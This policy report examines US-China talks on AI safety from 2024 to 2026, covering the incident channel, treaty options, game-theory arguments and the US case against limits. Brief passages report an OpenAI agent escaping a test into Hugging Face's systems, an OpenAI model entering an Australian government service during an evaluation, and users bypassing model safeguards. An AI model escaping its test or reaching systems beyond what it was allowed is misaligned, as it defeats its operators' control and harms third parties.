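# US-China cooperation on AI safety: obstacles, prospects and the case for and against a treaty

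## Background: what an AI safety agreement between rivals would involve

The United States and China build the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and each regards the other as its chief military rival. Under an AI safety agreement, they would work together to reduce some danger from those systems while still competing over almost everything else. President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed in May 2026 to open government talks on AI. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reported that in September they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. Whether they go further depends a good deal on what each would have to give up at each step, and on whether either could tell if the other was cheating.

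### Frontier models and the dangers that cross borders

The talks mostly concern *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a general-purpose model as one that can perform a wide variety of tasks. The same model can therefore draft a contract and search software for security holes. The frontier moves quickly. The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), which has contributors from American and Chinese laboratories, puts the models that anyone can download 3 to 12 months behind the best ones. Government rules need a more precise definition than "most capable". A US executive order of June 2026 covers models above a certain threshold of advanced cyber capabilities, according to the law firm Alston & Bird's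 *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*.

Researchers use *superintelligence* for AI far better than humans at nearly all mental tasks, but since September 2026 the Trump administration has used "super intelligence", or SI, for AI of every kind. So the White House announced a channel for "SI incidents", while the Chinese government's text of the same outcome has "AI incidents"; ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The White House also said that the two leaders had agreed on the new term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The ambiguity does little harm in a summit announcement, but it would matter a great deal in an agreement that limited "superintelligence".

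Three dangers from frontier models cross borders whatever the two governments think of each other. One is misuse by terrorists or criminals. The Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University warns that small groups or individuals could gain biological capabilities that only advanced state laboratories used to have. Bengio and colleagues, in the Singapore document, report that models already surpass PhD-level experts on some benchmarks of biological and chemical misuse, and that users can consistently bypass the safeguards. They also report that new models raised the number of vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. Even with a model that scores well on these benchmarks, an attacker would still need materials and practical skill to make a weapon, and defenders can use the same vulnerability reports to fix their software. But attackers can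 use a model released in one country just as effectively against hospitals in the other.

Accidents are another danger. The most serious kind is *loss of control*, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop or correct it. Milder incidents of this kind have already occurred. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) describes how an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped during a test into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and how an open-source model from the Chinese developer Z.ai helped to contain it. Xiao, deputy director of the Tsinghua center, takes the episode as evidence that international cooperation is needed. It supports that conclusion less strongly than Xiao suggests, because anyone can download an open model without Beijing's permission. It does show that one company's test can cause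 an emergency at another organisation.

The remaining danger is that AI speeds up a military crisis. A false warning, or a cyber operation that an AI system launches by mistake, could look like a deliberate attack, and Xiao points out that mistrustful governments may have little time to find out which it was. AI advice could also make a crisis worse. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested eight frontier models on 151 nuclear-policy scenarios and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for one Chinese model, ERNIE, to 23% for another, GLM. The models' inconsistency is perhaps more worrying than these averages. When the researchers asked a model the same escalation question five times, all five answers agreed in only 43% of cases.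 In the simulated crises of *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), models readily threatened nuclear action and never chose even a symbolic concession when they were losing. These findings come from multiple-choice tests and war games. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of nuclear use, but those humans may still choose from options that an AI system has drawn up.

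### Why restraint is hard between rivals

Common dangers do not by themselves produce agreements. International relations scholars explain part of the difficulty with the *security dilemma*, in which steps one state takes for its own defence make a rival less secure, so the rival responds in kind. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, gives the example of the British navy before the First World War. Britain needed a fleet strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any fleet that strong could also cut off Germany's trade and isolate its colonies, whatever Britain intended. Germany built a powerful navy of its own, and the British objected that it could only be an offensive weapon aimed at them.

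Jervis analyses the problem with two simple games. Each state either holds back (C, for cooperate) or presses ahead (D, for defect), and a pair of letters gives the outcome, the state's own choice first. In the Prisoner's Dilemma a state ranks the outcomes like this:

DC > CC > DD > CD

It would most like to press ahead alone and most fears holding back alone. If the game happens only once, pressing ahead is the only rational move for both, and they finish at DD, which each likes less than CC. If it repeats indefinitely, cooperation becomes possible. In the Stag Hunt the top two places change over:

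CC > DC > DD > CD

Here shared restraint is everyone's first choice, and a state presses ahead only because it suspects that the other will.

Much of the disagreement over AI is about which ranking of outcomes applies. Someone who expects the first country with superintelligence to dominate the other sees a Prisoner's Dilemma, or a game even less favorable to cooperation, in which a state is so confident of winning the race that it prefers mutual defection (DD) to mutual cooperation (CC). Someone who expects superintelligence to escape its builder's control sees a Stag Hunt, because a country would then gain nothing by building it alone.

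The ranking can also go wrong if it omits an outcome. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum about a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. Its author, W. G. Nicholson, weighed three cases: only Britain builds, only Russia builds, or both build and Britain has spent a good deal of money to be no better off. He favoured building, but did not mention the case in which neither side builds.

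In *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis argues that states are more likely to cooperate when cooperation brings larger gains, when cheating brings smaller ones, when a breakdown would hurt both sides, and when each expects the other to cooperate. Fear of being cheated drives the dilemma most strongly, since a state that can survive a broken promise can wait to see what its rival does. Cooperation is also easier if defence has the advantage over attack and if defensive preparations look different from offensive ones. Defensive and offensive uses of AI are hard to tell apart, because a model that finds software flaws for the engineers who repair them will find the same flaws for attackers.

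Rosato (2026) doubts that such conditions matter much, arguing in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma* that great powers always face the security dilemma and that it almost always makes them compete. If that is right, agreements that don't affect the balance of power might survive, but limits on frontier models probably would not. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by contrast, cites the history of arms control as proof that extreme, shared risks can lead even rival powers to cooperate.

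Rivals can also manage each other without an agreement through *deterrence*, in which one side prevents an action by making the other expect to lose more than it gains. PolicyEd's *Deterrence By Denial* uses a standard example, Taiwan. Taiwan and the United States try to convince Beijing that an invasion would fail, or that China would lose more than it could gain. The threat must be clear and credible, but neither side has to trust the other, which is much of the method's appeal. Deterrence leaves a gap in AI safety because threats only influence decisions. A threat may keep a government from starting a dangerous project, but it cannot keep a model from malfunctioning once the project is under way.

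### From a shared statement to a verified limit

The possible agreements differ mainly in what a state must give up. A shared statement takes away little more than the freedom to say the opposite in public. For example, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC in November 2026 that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Officials on both sides can build on such a statement, but "involved" covers both a commander who studies the evidence for an hour and one who presses a button when the machine suggests it.

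If the two governments exchange testing practices, they give up some secrecy. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body, tests models for national security risks before release. It does so under agreements with the major developers that Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, describes as voluntary. Bessent has said that the talks with China will cover how to assess advanced models before deployment, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). Bengio and colleagues argue in the Singapore document that sharing much of what safety research learns serves every party "at little to no competitive cost". That is plausible for general methods, such as how to notice that a model has recognised a test, but less so for the tests themselves. A good test of whether a model can help to make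 a pathogen has to spell out which steps are hard, and each country could learn from the results what the other's best models can do.

To use an incident channel, a government must tell a rival that something has gone wrong, perhaps before its own public knows, and the rival must believe it. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, describe the proposal as a notification system for AI incidents that threaten national security. Xiao proposes that it also cover unexpected behaviour by frontier models, large failures in critical infrastructure and newly discovered vulnerabilities, and that it begin modestly, with named emergency contacts in the relevant agencies. Diplomats call this a *confidence-building measure*, a step that lowers the risk of misreading without limiting what either side may build. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap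 for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that the leaders' endorsement will produce "a channel rather than a process" without agencies that can evaluate models and define thresholds.

The two governments might agree to ban one use of AI, for instance by promising never to let an AI system decide to launch a nuclear weapon. Each would give up a military option, which is a small sacrifice if neither side wanted it and a large one if one of them thinks that machine speed would win a war. The main weakness of such a ban is that it is hard to verify, because the forbidden thing may be a few lines of software inside a command system that no government will open to foreigners.

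The strongest type of agreement is a verified limit on AI development itself. *Verification* means checking that the other parties are keeping an agreement. The draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would move the parties gradually from transparency measures to a ban on training above a set threshold, with monitoring of chip production, checks on how owners use their chips, and restrictions on some research. A state that signed would give up the chance to pull ahead and much of its privacy. Most such schemes rely on monitoring *compute*, the processing power used to train and run models, because frontier training has needed very large data centers, which are hard to hide. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) acknowledges that more efficient algorithms could weaken this method. It also describes an intermediate option, in which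 states require safety testing and monitoring but don't limit capability.

Technical tools alone cannot yet verify compliance with an agreement. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, say that many of the ideal tools are not yet feasible, and that physical inspection of data centers can often replace them. Weaker tools therefore mean that each side must admit more foreign inspectors, which may be the hardest term for two military rivals to accept.

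### Legal form, and who does the talking

How much an agreement restricts the two governments does not depend on how binding it is. They could sign a treaty that only sets up a hotline, or their presidents could informally agree to limit AI training. A *political understanding* depends on the leaders who reach it keeping their word. It needs no vote in a legislature, so it is quick to conclude and just as quick to drop. A *treaty* creates obligations under international law that outlast the leaders who signed it. In the United States it needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, which would be hard to get for any agreement with Beijing. Even then a state can leave, as the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. Jervis counts leaders' inability to bind their successors, however sincere they are, among the basic problems of international politics.

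Diplomats call talks between governments *Track 1* and unofficial talks between experts from the two countries *Track 2*. The meeting of American and Chinese officials in Geneva in May 2024 was Track 1. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls it a mismatch because the United States sent technical experts, while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials. Track 2 participants often know the technology well but cannot make commitments on anyone's behalf. Xiao calls this an "expertise-authority gap". Xiao adds that researchers from the two countries have fewer and fewer chances to meet, and need to be able to do so without fearing for their future travel or their employers.

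### Five views of what to do

There are five competing views on which of these agreements, if any, is worth having. The first is that the United States should keep its lead and accept no limits on it. Trump took a similar position in Shenzhen in November 2026, when he opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The second, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, relies on deterrence, with each state threatening to sabotage any project that would give the other AI dominance. Third, advocates of limited cooperation want steps such as incident warnings and common testing methods, without a treaty or a ceiling on what either side builds. Fourth, supporters of a binding treaty argue that only verified limits can keep superintelligence from arriving before anyone knows how to control it. The fifth view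 is Beijing's, which combines Xi's calls for safety coordination and human control with a complaint about American proposals to sanction Chinese AI companies. Xiao reports that the Ministry of Commerce said these proposals reflect double standards and "AI hegemonism".

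## What the two governments have agreed so far

US and Chinese officials have held two acknowledged rounds of talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024 and in New York in September 2026, and their presidents have discussed it at five meetings. These talks and meetings have produced a sentence about nuclear weapons, a standing dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. The US government also reports an understanding about military decisions, but none of these outcomes limits which AI systems either country may build.

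### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Woodside, California, in November 2023 that their governments should talk about AI. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side. Yang Tao, head of the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side. The two governments issued separate accounts and no joint statement. The Americans said they had raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry, and that the United Nations should be the main forum for governing AI. Neither side announced a commitment or a date for a second round.

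Biden and Xi reached a more definite agreement in Lima on 16 November 2024, two months before Biden left office. They affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and added that both countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. Both governments included the nuclear statement in their accounts of the meeting. Washington gave up little by agreeing to it, because the Biden administration had already adopted the same rule for American forces in 2022, but Beijing had not publicly taken this position before. The leaders did not define control, so it is unclear from the two accounts whether the statement covers AI in early-warning systems or AI that draws up the options from which a president chooses. The leaders also set up no way of checking compliance.

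### The lapse, and Beijing in May 2026

The Geneva talks then lapsed. Officials held no second round before Biden left office, and the Trump administration did not revive the talks for well over a year, although Trump and Xi met in Busan in October 2025. Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) reported in July that a new round was planned and described it as the first US-China dialogue on AI under the Trump administration. The two rounds were 28 months apart. This gap did not break any agreement, because the two sides had never agreed to meet again.

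The revival began with Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, and Beijing presented AI as one of the results. On 19 May, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that the two leaders had had constructive exchanges on AI and had agreed to hold a dialogue between the two governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Guo was answering a question at a daily press briefing and gave no date, agenda or lead agency. Washington did not at first present the dialogue as an outcome. The title of the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) of 17 May referred to historic deals for American workers, farmers and industry, and the text opened with a pledge to build a relationship of "strategic stability".

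The two governments' accounts of the visit also differed on other subjects. The Asia Group's *Washington and Beijing Produce Divergent Readouts on Trump-Xi Summit* found that the White House stressed purchases, including 200 Boeing aircraft, while Chinese officials called the commercial results preliminary. Beijing ranked Taiwan first among bilateral issues, while the White House fact sheet left it out. The White House's silence on AI therefore does not necessarily mean that Trump had refused anything, but it suggests that in May the dialogue mattered more to Beijing, or at least that Beijing saw more benefit in announcing it. The specialists consulted for DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were cautious about how much the new channels would achieve.

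### New York and Washington, September 2026

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took charge of the American side. On 16 September, Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Bessent was open to discussing "shared risks" with China. Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York the following weekend, just before Xi's state visit.

Bessent and He are trade negotiators, and AI was one item in a trade negotiation. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported the AI talks as part of economic and trade consultations. Three days later, the Ministry of Commerce said that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", in the eighth round of those consultations, and that it would handle follow-up through the same mechanism, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported.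 Some press reports shortened this to "first AI dialogue", but diplomats and security officials had already led AI talks in Geneva in 2024. Putting trade negotiators in charge has an advantage, because Bessent and He meet often and report to leaders who want results. However, a dispute over tariffs could now stop the safety talks too.

In New York, the United States proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents that bear on national security. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported this proposal alongside Trump's public statements. On the morning of 24 September, hours before meeting Xi, Trump posted that super intelligence would be a big topic, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is", and that China agreed. Later that day, standing next to Trump, Xi said that AI development should always remain under human control. The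 two positions are compatible only if keeping AI under human control requires no new measures.

The conversation indoors seems to have gone further than the post. Sputnik's *白宫：中美两国元首同意将相关新兴技术称为“超级智能”，而非“人工智能* (2026), a Russian state agency's report in Chinese, says Xi told Trump that the two countries compete in AI but can do more by cooperating, and that each should use its strengths instead of guarding against the other. It says Trump replied that AI concerns the future of humanity and that the two countries should keep talking and cooperate more.

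Roytburg reports that the day before the summit Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, proposed a broader plan to the UN Security Council. Governments would start with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. They would then develop ways to verify each other's commitments, and after that set up a global alert system. Washington and Beijing have begun with a bilateral version of the alert system and have not taken up the rest.

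### The two September texts compared

Each government published its own list of results after the visit. The White House released its *Fact Sheet* (2026) on 25 September, and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the fact sheet's passage on AI in full. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the whole Chinese list, in which AI is item seven. The two passages on AI match so closely that they probably come from a single negotiated draft, though some differences remain.

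| Point | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Status of the dialogue | "established" | "agree on the establishment of" |
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | to exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | to exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
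| Channel | for "SI incidents" | for "AI incidents" |
| Agreed word for the technology | "super intelligence", not "artificial intelligence" | no equivalent |

The last row is the most important because the Chinese list records no agreement on a new name. On 29 September, four days after the administration published its account, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an executive order replacing "artificial intelligence" as the official American term. The two terms should cover the same incidents, but American and Chinese officials will use different words when they write to each other. More important, the episode is a reason to be careful when only one government reports what both leaders agreed.

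The American wording, "by" November rather than "in" November, would allow a meeting in October, and Sputnik's Chinese version of it reads closer to "before November". A Yonhap report in the Korea Times suggested that the White House meant the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen. If so, Washington could count the summit as the next exchange, while Beijing might still expect a separate session of officials.

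In Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026), Foreign Minister Wang Yi says that the leaders agreed to make good use of the dialogue and to "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI". Joint prevention would require the two governments to act together, but both published texts only provide for them to exchange views and pass on warnings.

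The wording used to describe the overall relationship has also changed. In May the White House based it on "fairness and reciprocity", and in September both governments added "respect" before those words. Wang explained that this means respecting each side's core interests and major concerns. By November, Bessent described the basis as "balance and reciprocity", according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). Officials who change the central phrase of the relationship this freely will probably not feel strictly bound by a sentence about AI.

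American officials also quickly limited how far the dialogue could go. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

The Chinese list ends with an item outside the eight outcomes, and Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) also describes it as additional. The two militaries plan to sign a memorandum of understanding "as soon as possible" on preventing crises and communicating during them. The item does not mention AI, although a malfunctioning AI system could do the most harm in a military crisis. ABC News quoted Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, who saw the working-level and military contacts as an effort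 to make stability between the two countries less dependent on their leaders.

### Bessent's speech and the terms of the incident channel

Bessent gave the fullest public description of the arrangement on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release and in "keeping human judgment firmly in command". They had also agreed on a direct way to alert each other to serious incidents. He warned that the two countries' interests would not always coincide.

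The part about testing is the most substantial, but so far it is only what the United States expects. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that China's public summary did not list testing or human authority among the dialogue's subjects.

Few of the channel's terms are publicly known. It is bilateral, and either government should be able to use it to notify the other swiftly of a serious incident involving its own models. EconoTimes found no public statement of who would staff it, what would count as a reportable incident or what either side should do after an alert. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, had noted the missing threshold in September, and further statements over the next seven weeks did not include one. The channel's public terms are less detailed than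 those of the Cold War "red telephone", to which some commentators have likened it. The 1963 memorandum that created that line between Washington and Moscow had an annex listing its circuits and equipment.

Officials have described the channel's purpose in more than one way. In New York the Americans proposed notice of incidents that bear on national security. The September texts refer to incidents without qualification, and Bessent's speech refers to serious ones. The difference matters for cases like one in June 2026, when an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Under the plain wording of the September texts, Washington should have told Beijing. Under the national security test, it probably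 did not need to, since the system belonged to a third country and held statistics. Chinese officials would still have good reason to want to know that an American model had accidentally entered a government network, because the same could happen to one of theirs.

Even a clear threshold would not settle what the receiving government should do. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues that the two countries lack both shared criteria for giving notice and a common understanding of how to respond, so one could still mistake a technical failure for an attack. A more basic difficulty is that companies build the models in both countries, and a government can pass on only what a company has told it or what it has found out for itself. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information,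 but warns that distrust could hinder even that.

These gaps are unsurprising two months after a summit. But they mean the public knows only that the two governments have decided to build a channel, and nobody outside those governments can yet judge whether it would work.

### Shenzhen, 19 November 2026

Trump and Xi met for about an hour during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen, three days after Washington had tightened its restrictions on advanced AI chips. Ng (2026) reports their opening remarks in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Xi spoke about stable relations and managing differences, while Trump spoke about oil shipments, Iran, the trade balance and farmers. Neither leader mentioned AI in the remarks that Ng quotes. Everything known about their discussion of AI comes from two American interviews, which describe different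 things.

Trump told NBC that the leaders had discussed super intelligence and thought it good to have at least "minimum guardrails", but had not gone into what the minimum would be, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he said that he opposed strong regulation of AI and would not allow it. His support for minimum guardrails is still a small change from September, when he wanted to leave matters exactly where they were. The agreement has almost no content because the two governments have not discussed a definition, so each can call its existing rules the minimum.

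Bessent gave CNBC a more specific account on 20 November, which AsiaOne quotes at length. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first statement would cover a drone's choice of target, but the other two might not, since few people would call a single strike a major operation. It is also unclear what human involvement would require of a commander in practice. All three statements go beyond the Lima agreement, which dealt with nuclear weapons, but they also replace "control" with the weaker "involved".

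There is also less evidence that Beijing agreed to the Shenzhen understanding. Both governments published the Lima sentence, but the Shenzhen understanding is known from Treasury Secretary Bessent's answers in a television interview. The Chinese statement that Ng cites from that day, by the Ministry of Commerce, was about trade. Xi may well have said something similar to what Bessent reported, since he had called for human control of AI at the White House in September. But the White House had also reported an agreement to use the term "super intelligence", and the Chinese list did not include it. Bessent's account is best read as one side's report of a conversation, and it is not known whether Beijing accepts "any" decisions or only "major" ones.

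### The November round and the meeting in Miami

Public evidence does not show whether the dialogue round promised for November took place. On 17 November, the day before the Shenzhen summit opened, EconoTimes reported that the governments had not announced a date for the round. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary by Gilad Abiri on what the two sides should discuss next, appeared on 24 November, after the summit, with a caption that still said the next round was set for November. So Caixin, at least, did not count the summit as the round. Washington could still do so, since Bessent had said before the trip that the summit would "advance" the dialogue. If no officials met, the dialogue missed the first date that both governments had put in writing. A delay of a few weeks would matter less than a failure to name a new date, which is how the Geneva channel ended.

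Abiri proposes that the dialogue turn to what developers must do before they release a system. This is close to the exchange on testing that Bessent described in New York, and it would give officials a concrete subject to discuss.

Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Reuters, in a report carried by AsiaOne, expected them to take up the final form of tariff cuts on some $30 billion of goods in each direction and the future of a trade truce that Ng says runs until 10 January 2027. The governments have announced no AI agreement for signature. One is unlikely at the wider G20, since the United States has asked the group not to govern AI, as Stan reported. At their own meeting, the two leaders could still name the officials who will run the incident channel or issue a shared version of the sentence on military decisions, neither of which would require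 new trade negotiations.

### Why none of this is a treaty

The two governments have published parallel lists of results, but they have not announced a treaty or any other text that creates legal obligations, and Trump has sent nothing to the Senate. They can fulfil a promise to "exchange views" just by talking, and they have no obligation to use the channel until someone defines what counts as an incident. The lists provide for no inspections, no penalty for silence and no withdrawal procedure.

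The Trump administration intends this. Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI, and Kratsios repeated the point after the summit. Beijing speaks more favorably of governance, but it asked for no more than Washington did in its own September list. Like other political understandings, these depend on the leaders who reached them, and also on their trade negotiators. The planned military memorandum would be more formal than anything the two sides have done on AI, but governments usually choose a memorandum of understanding when they want a written arrangement without a legal obligation.

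## The case that the United States should keep its lead and accept no limits

President Trump has opposed binding rules on AI since his first week back in office because he believes the United States is ahead and would lose its lead under such rules. His officials have developed this belief into an argument about war, China and safety, and senior Republicans in Congress agree with much of it. The argument explains much of why Washington will talk to Beijing about AI but has promised so little.

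### The official texts

On 20 January 2025 Trump revoked President Biden's main order on AI, which had required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which made it American policy to "sustain and enhance" the country's global dominance in AI in order to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. The order does not define dominance, so it sets no point at which the lead would be large enough for officials to trade some of it away.

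The order also called for a plan, which the White House published in July 2025 as *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*. The plan compares competition in AI to the space race and argues that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem "will set global AI standards and reap broad economic and military benefits". It recommends that the United States sell its allies complete packages of American chips, models and software, so that they do not turn to rivals, and enforce its chip export controls more strictly. It also calls for the United States to resist Chinese influence in the United Nations and other international bodies, whose AI proposals it criticises as burdensome regulation and vague codes of conduct.

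Kratsios, the White House science adviser, took this position to the UN Security Council in September 2025. "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control," he said, and Trump repeated this at the General Assembly a year later. Neither man objected to every kind of international check. The day before Kratsios spoke, Trump had offered to lead an effort to enforce the ban on biological weapons with an AI verification system. That system would use AI to check compliance with the ban, without foreign inspection of American AI.

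Trump restated his opposition in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, at a meeting of Pacific leaders that Xi had opened. He called super intelligence "almost completely good", with some bad elements that needed careful management. Reports differ on what he said next. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which draws on White House pool reports, says he opposed "any form of robust regulation". A Turkish report, Anadolu Ajansı's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026), gives the phrase as "globalist regulation", and Castillo and Kurtenbach (2026), in *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics*, also quote the word "globalist". If he said "robust", he was ruling out strong American laws as well as international ones. "Globalist" is more likely, since it appears in two of the three reports and matches his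 language at the UN.

President Trump wants few rules on AI at home. On 21 September he dismissed the worry that "AI is going to kill us" and wrote "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" (Johnson, 2026, *Citing China, President Trump doubles down on hands-off approach to AI regulation*). He added that the United States was leading China and that he was going to keep it that way.

### The War Department's strategy of January 2026

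The Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Department of Defense since September 2025, turned this general aim into orders on 9 January. Its *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* is a six-page memorandum from Secretary Pete Hegseth to the department's senior leaders and commanders. Hegseth issued it with two related memoranda and gave a speech on the subject three days later, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026).

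Hegseth wants every part of the department to become an "AI-first" fighting force. He expects military AI to remain a race for the foreseeable future and concludes that "speed wins". He does not estimate how close any competitor is, and he never names China. He says the accelerating pace of innovation in America's own private sector is driving the race, so by his account the American military must keep up with American companies.

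The memorandum starts seven "Pace-Setting Projects", each under a single leader.

| Project | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Elite units and technology companies try out new ways of fighting with AI and against it |
| Agent Network | AI agents help to manage battles, from planning a campaign to "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to striking it |
| Ender's Foundry | Better simulations keep American forces ahead of opponents who use AI |
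| Open Arsenal | Technical intelligence about an enemy becomes a weapon "in hours not years" |
| Project Grant | Deterrence moves from "static postures" to "dynamic pressure" |
| GenAI.mil | Three million staff get leading American models, at every level of classification |
| Enterprise Agents | The department works out how to build AI agents for its office work quickly and securely |

Hegseth gave each project six months, until July 2026, to demonstrate a first version with its intended users, and required monthly progress reports to the deputy secretary. Each military service, combatant command and defence agency had 30 days to choose at least three projects of its own to follow these. An office that refuses a request for data from the department's chief AI officer must justify the refusal within seven days. Suppliers must be able to deliver their newest models within 30 days of public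 release, which is a primary criterion for buying models. Within 180 days, new contracts for AI services were to allow "any lawful use", so that a company's usage policy could not rule out a legal military application.

Hegseth writes that the department must accept that moving too slowly is a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", though he estimates neither risk. AI researchers use *alignment* for the degree to which a system does what its makers intend. In a large bureaucracy the word can also mean agreement among offices, and Hegseth does not say which he means. The surrounding orders suggest that he would accept imperfect alignment of both kinds. He wants to remove "blockers" in testing, evaluation and certification, and he creates a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not written into statute. He also tells officials to treat trade-offs between risks "as if we were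 at war".

His deputies and allies talk the same way. GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document* quotes Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, as saying "Speed defines victory in the AI era," and Hegseth as speaking of "pushing all of our chips in" on AI as a fighting force.

### The argument step by step

None of these officials has set out the whole case in one place, but their statements fit together into five steps:

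1. AI will decide which country is militarily stronger.
2. A clear American lead deters China from starting a war.
3. Limits on AI hold back only the side that obeys them.
4. The United States cannot rely on China to obey.
5. Negotiating limits would therefore cost the United States more than it could gain.

Bessent has made the most extreme version of the claim about military power, warning in September that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). Hegseth predicts more cautiously that AI will "re-define the character of military affairs over the next decade". The reasoning behind both statements is that forces with better AI could plan and strike before an enemy could react, and use their models to find flaws in its networks. A lead might also grow by itself if each generation of models helped engineers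 build the next.

Officials say less about how a lead prevents war, and Hegseth mentions deterrence only when describing Project Grant. They rely on the ordinary logic of deterrence, which works only if Beijing knows about the American advantage and believes in it. Software is harder to show to a rival than an aircraft carrier, and a government that demonstrates its best cyber weapon may lose the use of it.

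David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, has pointed out that the United States is "not the only country that has advanced AI labs", and Johnson quotes him as adding that "we have to win this AI race". The Associated Press' *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China, Bessent Says* (2026) reported that Trump has also resisted calls to slow down, arguing that this would help China catch up. Both men were answering people who want American rules for American companies, and the point is a good one against that proposal because such rules would not apply in China. A treaty would apply there, so to use the point against one, they would also have to argue that China would cheat.

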